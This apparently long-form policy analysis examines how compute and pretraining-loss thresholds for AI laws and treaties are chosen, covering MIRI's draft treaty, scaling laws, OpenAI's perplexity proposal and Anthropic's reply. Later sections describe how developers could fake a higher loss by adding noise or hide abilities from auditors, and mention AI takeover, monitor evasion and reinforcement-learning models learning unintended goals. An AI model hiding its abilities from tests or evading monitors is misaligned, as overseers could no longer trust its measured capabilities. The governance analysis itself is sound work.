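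That position would answer Sacks's complaint about costs if the bill followed it, but the leaked definition of a frontier developer is wider and would catch more companies over time. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a commentary on its draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars. At that price, a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about ten million, which a well-funded start-up can pay.

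The complaint about the frontier is weaker because it applies only if the threshold is supposed to mark the frontier. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could help someone make a biological weapon, the existence of models 100 times larger would not make it any safer. But Anthropic would have to show that such models are dangerous, and the findings section is empty.

Some researchers propose dropping the model-based trigger altogether and regulating companies according to, for example, their total annual spending on AI research or compute (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

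### A thousandfold spread among treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, some of which name a compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling, ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre (2025) both propose a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. Miotti heads the campaign group ControlAI, and Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute.

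| Proposal | Ceiling on training | Cost of a run at the ceiling, at MIRI's price |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, with monitoring from 10²² | about $1 million |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | about $10 million |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | about $1 billion |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about $1 billion |

The proposals are all meant to stop companies and governments from building AI that nobody can control, but the highest compute ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. In the dispute over the IAEA's plutonium value, the figures differ by a factor of eight.

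The figures differ mainly because drafters chose different distances from the frontier, not because their measurements conflict. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would permit new models about as large as today's leading ones, while a ceiling of 10²⁴ would forbid training even a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10²⁴.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* takes its example threshold of 10²⁵ from existing regulatory proposals, where crossing it brings closer scrutiny. In a pause, the same threshold would determine whether training is allowed at all, and the paper gives no separate argument that 10²⁵ is the right figure for that purpose. Under its proposal, an expert panel would make later corrections.

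### How MIRI arrived at 10²⁴

MIRI's commentary gives a much fuller argument. Its premise is that the drafters don't know how much compute would be enough to produce superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other ability that MIRI fears. MIRI does not think scaling laws can provide these figures while algorithms and data keep improving. It also suspects that current models are close to some of those abilities. Companies have said they can't rule out that their models could give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI has said it plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI therefore wants a conservative ceiling, and compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

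This is a good argument for a low ceiling, but the same ignorance could justify 10²³ or 10²⁰ FLOP as well as 10²⁴. One reader of MIRI's post thought it possible that somebody could build a superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, and said that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low. MIRI sets its limit higher partly because it doesn't want to forbid useful models that pose little risk. To limit the loss of such models, its draft treaty lets people keep using models trained before the agreement, including those far above 10²⁴ FLOP, and invites exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

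Part of the argument rests on experience. MIRI judges that the frontier models of the time, the largest of which had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, were not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about. If this is right, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP has a safety margin of at least a factor of 100, as long as training methods stay the same.

They will not stay the same before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI assumed would be in one to two years. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. On that estimate, a run at the ceiling two years later would achieve what had previously taken

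10²⁴ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about twice what DeepSeek-R1 used, and it reduces a hundredfold margin to about elevenfold. MIRI adds that the recent trend seems to be much faster. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the whole hundredfold margin would be gone in two years. The delay is therefore a strong reason for a low figure, but MIRI does not say how much it lowered the ceiling because of it. Scher and colleagues published the draft about a year ago, and no government has adopted it.

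MIRI wanted the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP to be high enough that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. A single H100 running at peak speed would need nearly four months to perform that many operations, so hobbyists would stay below it. Small laboratories would still be affected, because a run of that size costs about $10,000 at MIRI's price. Even the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example would need advance approval and monitoring.

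The last step, which MIRI calls a gamble, is to assume that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using methods that existed before the agreement. The draft treaty tries to keep methods from improving by restricting research and limiting monitored runs to a list of approved techniques. Nobody would check the techniques used in runs below 10²² FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that illicit research will not make 10²² FLOP enough to train a superintelligence.

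The second assumption is riskier than it looks. Illicit research would have to make training 100 times more efficient before a run of 10²² FLOP could match one of 10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods. At a threefold gain each year, that would take about four years, and the restrictions should slow it down. But someone breaking the research rules may break the compute rules as well. The 16 H100s allowed outside monitored facilities could perform 10²³ operations in about 73 days at peak speed, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would then be enough to match the 10²⁴ FLOP run. MIRI acknowledges that unmonitored chips would remain a problem, especially in large hidden clusters.

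A higher limit would be easier for inspectors to check, but MIRI gave this little weight. Political acceptance also favours a figure above 10²⁴. Another reader noted that 10²⁴ is far below the European and Californian thresholds, and suspected that legislators had chosen those for political feasibility rather than through safety analysis. MIRI replied that its post was meant to help with that analysis. MIRI is not committed to the exact numbers, and Scher and colleagues call the figures in the draft their best guesses and say they need further study.

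### A cap on the share of compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that each leading company spend no more than about 15% of its compute on capabilities research, which limits a proportion of compute instead of an amount. Capabilities research covers training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms and data, and any safety research that also makes models more capable. Each company would log and classify every job on its chips, then publish the resulting shares for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's example, a company that is not limiting itself spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under a cap, it would move much of that 64% to serving customers and to safety research.

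The two researchers justify the figure by what it would achieve. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up the research that produces better AI systems. They do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to establish a more durable agreement. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

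This reason is more useful to negotiators, who could ask how long a cap of 10% or 25% would delay AI development. But they would have to trust a forecast of how quickly AI will accelerate its own development, which is among the most disputed questions in the field. The amount of compute allowed under a percentage cap also grows with the company's total. If the company in the example cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15%, that research would use as much compute as before once the company's total had grown by a factor of about 4.3. The cap could still slow the company compared with having no cap, but it doesn't limit the size of a model.

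Inspectors would also have to judge what each job was for, and Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. On the website that sets out the proposal in full, they estimate that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% might really be at 21%.

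### What could prove each figure wrong

The reasons behind these figures are of four kinds, and different evidence would undermine each of them.

| Kind of reason | Figures that rest on it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the current frontier | 10²⁵ in the AI Act and probably 10²⁶ in the executive order | many developers train larger models |
| Precaution | MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ | someone trains a dangerous model below it, or much larger models prove safe |
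| Administrative convenience | MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²², the revenue tests, 10²⁶ as copied by the states | the people it was meant to spare start to cross it |
| Modelled effect | the 15% share | AI research does not slow as the model predicts |

The count of 33 models is already evidence of the first kind, but legislators cannot use it to decide whether to raise the threshold, because a larger frontier does not mean that models just above the old threshold are safe. They need some way to connect an amount of compute to what a model can do to decide that.

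## Deriving a compute figure from scaling laws

Scaling laws are the best-studied link between compute and ability. They are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. If a scaling law had a point like a critical mass, at which models became markedly more dangerous, negotiators could set the threshold there.

### The shape of the curve

Researchers call the prediction error the loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 1.91, the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens have a geometric mean of about 15%.

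Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size, data or compute. When they used compute as efficiently as they could, a tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held across eight orders of magnitude. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without reference to most details of its molecules, but acknowledged that they had no solid theory from which to derive the formulas. Some of the constants depend on how the text is divided into tokens and so have no "fundamental meaning".

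"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" contains one candidate for a natural threshold. At very large scales, one of its formulas predicts a lower loss than another allows for the available data. The two curves cross at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. By coincidence, this is almost the same as MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴. But the estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and the conjecture turned out to be wrong. Developers have since used more than a hundred times as much compute, and their models have kept improving.

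Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded from more than 400 training runs that developers were making models too large and giving them too little data. They summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the results of training runs. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

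Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade parameters against data. The split that gives the lowest loss is

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (C/6)/N, where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

For 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, and the predicted loss is

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.100 + 0.121 ≈ 1.91

The same calculation gives a loss of 1.85 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.80 at 10²⁶. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore raises the typical probability of the right token from 14.8% to 16.5%. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the loss above E, whether from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The curve therefore has no natural point at which to set a threshold, unlike plutonium, which has a critical mass needed to sustain a chain reaction.

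### Constants that move

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the same formula again. They got noticeably different constants, including 1.82 for E. Using both sets of constants, with the best split in each case, gives these losses:

| Training compute | Loss with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
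|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The gaps look small, but the curve is so flat that they matter a great deal for a threshold. Suppose negotiators had somehow agreed that models become dangerous at a loss of 1.91. The original constants would put the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP and the new ones at 10²⁵. If they had agreed on 1.80, the original constants would give 10²⁶, while on the new central estimate no amount of compute would be enough, because 1.80 is below E. (The standard error on the new E is 0.03, so even this is uncertain.)

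The original fit was wrong because the fitting program averaged errors it should have summed, which made it stop too early, as one of the lead researchers confirmed. The published uncertainty was also far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range for one of the exponents would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed that the range should be more than forty times wider. The main finding, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, still held.

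Better statistics can fix errors like these, but they can't make the constants universal. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually hold the architecture and training data fixed when they study scaling, and that the fitted values can change with the architecture and the range of model sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a "local empirical model" for this reason. Every row of the table is also an extrapolation, because Chinchilla, the largest model Hoffmann's team trained to test their conclusions, used only about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

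Even with the formula fixed, compute alone doesn't determine loss, which also depends on how a developer splits the compute between parameters and training tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a later model, used a similar amount of compute on 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tests. By the original formula, a developer using the best split could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute. Many developers now depart from the best split in the opposite direction from Gopher. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they train smaller models on much more data because such models are cheaper to run.

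This is less of a problem for a ban than it seems. A ban has to cover the best model someone could train within the limit, and the formula predicts the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can reach with a given method. It doesn't predict what a model with that loss can do.

### Telling a model from a person

MIRI calls loss "itself meaningless" until it is tied to real-world abilities. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) try to make this connection by asking how much text a model can write before an expert notices that it isn't human writing. They argue that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be at least as competent at writing them as the scientists it imitates.

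The loss above E measures how much the model's text differs from human text. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the model and a human are to write each token. Each token then gives the judge, on average, L − E units of evidence. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs ln 9, or about 2.2 units. Real people need more text than an ideal judge by some factor s, so in simplified form the number of tokens they need is

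k ≈ 2.2 × s / (L − E)

With the original constants, L − E is 0.22 at 10²⁴ FLOP, so an ideal judge would need about ten tokens. A person 50 times slower would need about 500.

To turn this into a compute figure, someone has to choose k and s. Epoch AI, where both researchers worked, later built a forecasting model on the method. It put a typical scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens and polled its own staff on s. The median answer was 53, with the middle 70% of the distribution running from about 10 to 290. Inserting these values into the simplified formula gives very different answers:

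| How much slower people are than an ideal judge | Compute needed to write an indistinguishable paper |
|---|---|
| 10 times | about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP |
| 53 times | about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 290 times | about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Developers have already exceeded the lowest of these figures, and the highest is more than a hundred million times the compute of today's leading models. The range is wide because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Producing text ten times longer before a judge notices that a model wrote it takes about three million times as much compute. The choice of k adds more uncertainty, since Epoch's 80% range for it is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

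Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimates highly speculative and propose an experiment to narrow them. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. This would measure s, but the method would still estimate an amount of compute that should be enough for human-level work. Drafters of a ban need to know the smallest amount that might be enough, which could be far lower because imitating people perfectly is a hard way to become competent. For example, a program can play Go extremely well without playing like a person.

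### Predicting test scores

Other researchers skip the theory and fit test scores to compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried six ways of predicting how the best models would score on six benchmarks, using data on 38 models. Predicting a score directly from training compute gave a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The most accurate method estimated a general ability score from a model's release date instead of its compute, then used that score to predict the benchmark result, with an error of about 8 points. The date probably works well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute.

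They also had to forecast from release dates because most leading developers no longer disclose their training compute. For January 2026, they predicted that models would solve 54% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a simple set-up and 87% with the best available one. In their own data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones, although its training compute was the same both times.

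Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closer to the question a treaty raises. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions and estimated a ceiling for each amount of pretraining compute, defined as the score that only 2% of models trained with that much compute exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on difficult science questions. They then checked whether ceilings fitted to older models still held for newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the expected 98%, but on mathematics the ceiling kept rising.

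This is good evidence that compute limits what developers can achieve with the methods available at the time. But the periods in the main test were short, with the last three lasting only three months each, so a ceiling that held in the test may not hold for the life of a treaty. Mathematical reasoning moved most, and it is closer than factual recall to what worries MIRI. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new architecture or training recipe could raise the ceiling without more compute.

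Researchers disagree about how regular such relationships are. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law in training compute. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on predicting test performance from loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend, which may explain why other teams get more regular results from a single well-controlled set-up. Inspectors could not assume that laboratories in rival states would all use such a set-up.

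### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If dangerous abilities appeared abruptly at a certain scale, that scale would be the nearest thing AI has to a critical mass. Some abilities have seemed to appear this way. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described many such jumps and called the abilities "emergent".

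Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. As that chance rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. If a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, scores would stay near zero and then jump, even though the underlying skill improved steadily.

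*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the scoring explanation accounts for some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests how abilities can appear suddenly even though loss curves are smooth. On this account, a model learns many separate skills abruptly, at partly random times, and the sum of these small jumps looks smooth. Larger models acquire the skills faster on average. The researchers also brought out an ability before it would have arisen naturally by transplanting the activity of a few internal components into a model.

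The scoring dispute matters less for choosing a threshold than it first appears. Someone misusing a model often needs the whole answer to be right, so a jump in how often that happens makes the model more dangerous even if the underlying skill grew steadily. But none of these findings yields a compute figure. The jumps come at different scales for different tasks and models, and if their timing is partly random, two models trained with the same compute could differ in whether they have learned a particular skill. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

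### The case for using compute anyway

Heim and Koessler accept most of this and still think compute is the best available trigger for regulation, because regulators can't get better measures of danger before training begins. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it to stay below a threshold will, with the same methods, usually get a weaker and so less dangerous model. They would even let regulators impose precautions based on compute alone, provided developers could have them lifted if the precautions proved unnecessary.

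In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), who then headed the research lab of the language model developer Cohere, argues that such thresholds are likely to fail. Hooker points out that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a higher or lower number, and that known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of private data, already occur in models far below both. Hooker also gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

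These comparisons count parameters rather than compute, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Zhang and colleagues' results bear on the dispute more directly and support both sides. Among models that had only been pretrained, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less, as Hooker would expect. After post-training, however, the best scores rose much more consistently with compute, as Heim and Koessler's argument requires.

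Hooker was also right to worry about static thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Hooker would replace fixed figures with a percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommends dynamic thresholds to policymakers. A dynamic threshold could work for deciding which models to examine, but it would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to stop development, because the permitted amount of compute would rise whenever developers trained larger models.

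Heim and Koessler complain that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They convincingly defend compute as an initial filter, but they don't answer, or claim to answer, Hooker's point that particular numbers lack justification. They say the risk at different amounts of compute is highly uncertain. They are also unsure whether a threshold should rise or fall over time, since better algorithms are a reason to lower it and evidence that models are harmless is a reason to raise it.

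Scaling laws would be more useful once an agreement is in force than while it is being drafted. MIRI suggests that forecasters might be able to make solid predictions if a halt had effectively stopped progress in algorithms and data. Inspectors could then train a series of small models with approved methods and use them to estimate the loss of a larger run before permitting it. The parties would still have to decide, on other grounds, what loss is too low, as they would under a 2026 proposal to limit loss directly.

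## Limiting pretraining loss instead of compute

Developers could limit pretraining loss itself, instead of limiting compute because it lowers loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed this on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes the proposal as partly a response to news that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

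Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki asks developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow.

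### OpenAI's numbers

OpenAI tested its base models, which have only been pretrained, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main results. The last column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
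|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

These losses are all far below 1.69, the lowest loss that Hoffmann and colleagues thought possible on their data. The figures are compatible because code is more predictable than ordinary writing and the two teams divided text into tokens differently. A limit of 0.70 is therefore undefined until the parties also agree on the test data and how to divide it into tokens.

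With those fixed, loss is the nearest thing yet to a natural scale for AI. Anyone who ran the same base model on the same data would get the same number, whatever chips or methods produced the model. A better training method lowers the loss even when compute stays the same, so a loss limit accounts for algorithmic progress, which a compute limit does not. Effective compute would too, but it is much harder to measure. Pachocki also has a theoretical reason for choosing loss: he thinks modern AI mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from training a model to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large dataset, and that surprising new abilities mainly come from doing this better.

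The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is still an extrapolation from a short record. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities to expect there and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". The bottom of the window is 0.08 below the model that produced new mathematics, and GPT-4 was also 0.08 below GPT-3.5, so the forecast is effectively that another drop of about that size will matter. No known theory gives any significance to 0.693, the value within the window at which the typical probability is exactly one half. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz's post on Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

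Equal reductions in loss may not correspond to equal gains in ability either. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly.

The lowest loss that a model could reach on OpenAI's code is also unknown, as Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above that floor, as in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. With unchanged methods, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would then take about 11 times as much compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 90 times as much if it is 0.6. The same limit could therefore be one model generation away or several.

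### How fast loss is falling

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's data two days after the post in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times faster after that, by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

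The estimate depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times. The cause is also disputed. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast fall could be a one-off. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

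According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This is some evidence that the acceleration is not just an artefact of OpenAI's data. But METR found no matching acceleration in two indices of overall capability. Three METR researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely changes.

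Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason at length. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted much of that progress.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

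The evidence compares loss with a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. It also gives figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
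| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also gives these scores for GPT-4o and o3, and attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. The loss barely changed between the two models. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

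This is strong evidence against limiting loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which includes "other measurements". Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Lower pretraining loss may still help reinforcement learning achieve more, since it would start from a better base model. The comparison can't show whether it does, because OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the same further training as o3.

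Kaplan also argues that if a limit stops developers from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model trained that way learns whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what its developers intended. The remaining drawback is that developers can change the loss figure by altering the training set-up or the test format.

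Anthropic would instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others but calls its evidence preliminary and circumstantial. Each measure would need its own limit, and choosing that limit would raise the same problem as choosing a level of loss.

### Comparing models that use different tokens

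Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Simply comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are.

For example, suppose that two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250:

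900 / 1,000 = 0.90 and 900 / 1,250 = 0.72

The second model appears to be far ahead, but only because its tokens are shorter. The remedy is to divide the total by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes:

loss per byte = loss per token × (tokens / bytes)

This gives 0.225 for both models. OpenAI employees replied to the objection by saying that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They seem to be right about the arithmetic. Davidmanheim's complaint is partly about good faith, because a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

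The adjustment may also matter within OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for a new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides code into fewer tokens, the loss per token goes up, which could hide some of the progress after GPT-4.

Test data is harder to standardise. oaoage says only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own code. Even on shared data, a model that has seen a lot of similar text has an advantage over an equally able model that hasn't. Two models could rank in opposite orders on a sample of Python programs and a sample of Chinese legal documents.

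### Cheating, and progress that builds up behind a limit

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which the AI Futures Project published on 2 December, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) analyse a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss than today's for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, though not as good as some other ways of slowing AI down.

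Larsen and colleagues worry that companies could manipulate the measure. People who cheat on benchmarks usually try to make a model look better than it is, but a company facing a loss limit would want its model to look worse. The paper's example is a very capable model that gives any token containing the letter Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test data makes its loss infinite.

An auditor would notice that at once, but a developer could be more subtle and mix the model's predictions with random noise, so that the right token usually gets only 90% of the probability the model gave it. This would raise the loss by at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.68 could then test at almost 0.79, and the developer could remove the noise after the test. Compute is harder to fake in this way because using less of it usually weakens the model, as Heim and Koessler argued.

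Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They admit it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to change its tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could raise the model's measured loss. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate.

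Another problem is that a limit on models doesn't stop research, so companies would keep finding better training methods that they couldn't fully use. If somebody leaked or stole these methods, or if a company broke the agreement, models could improve very quickly, perhaps nearly to where they would have been without a limit. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole the accumulated methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

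Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI down creates a similar build-up. Larsen's other proposal, the 15% cap on capabilities research, for example, would leave companies with chips they could quickly switch back to that research. They argue that such a build-up does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that the parties might never lift the limit all at once. They would still much prefer a version that also restricted research into pretraining algorithms.

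In reply to Kaplan's main objection, Larsen and colleagues argue that a loss limit would be incomplete but not harmful, because companies could add limits on post-training later. That argument depends on how good today's base models already are. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn a current base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems despite the limit. If so, a loss limit might be too late to help unless it came with restrictions on post-training.

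They also don't need Pachocki's window to be right. They think AI progress should slow down now because alignment, security and society's readiness are all inadequate, so they are not very concerned that nobody can tie a particular loss to a particular danger. In their simple version, the limit is whatever loss the leading models have reached when the agreement is made. Someone who doesn't already favour slowing down would have little reason to accept that limit.

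### What two rival states would need

Two governments would first need test data that neither side's developers had seen. A developer who knew the test could keep similar text out of the training data, making the model look weaker without greatly reducing its other abilities. Each government could contribute half of the material and seal it until the test, but the developer's computers would have to process the text without keeping a copy. Otherwise the governments would need a new sample for every test, and would have to run older models on it to keep results comparable.

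Inspectors would also need the base model, because the version a company sells has usually been through reinforcement learning, which can change its loss. They would need the probability the base model gives to each token, not just its text output, and proof that it came from the declared training run and wasn't a weaker substitute. Loss falls gradually during pretraining, so inspectors could measure it at intervals and stop the run at the limit, which is an advantage over testing a finished product.

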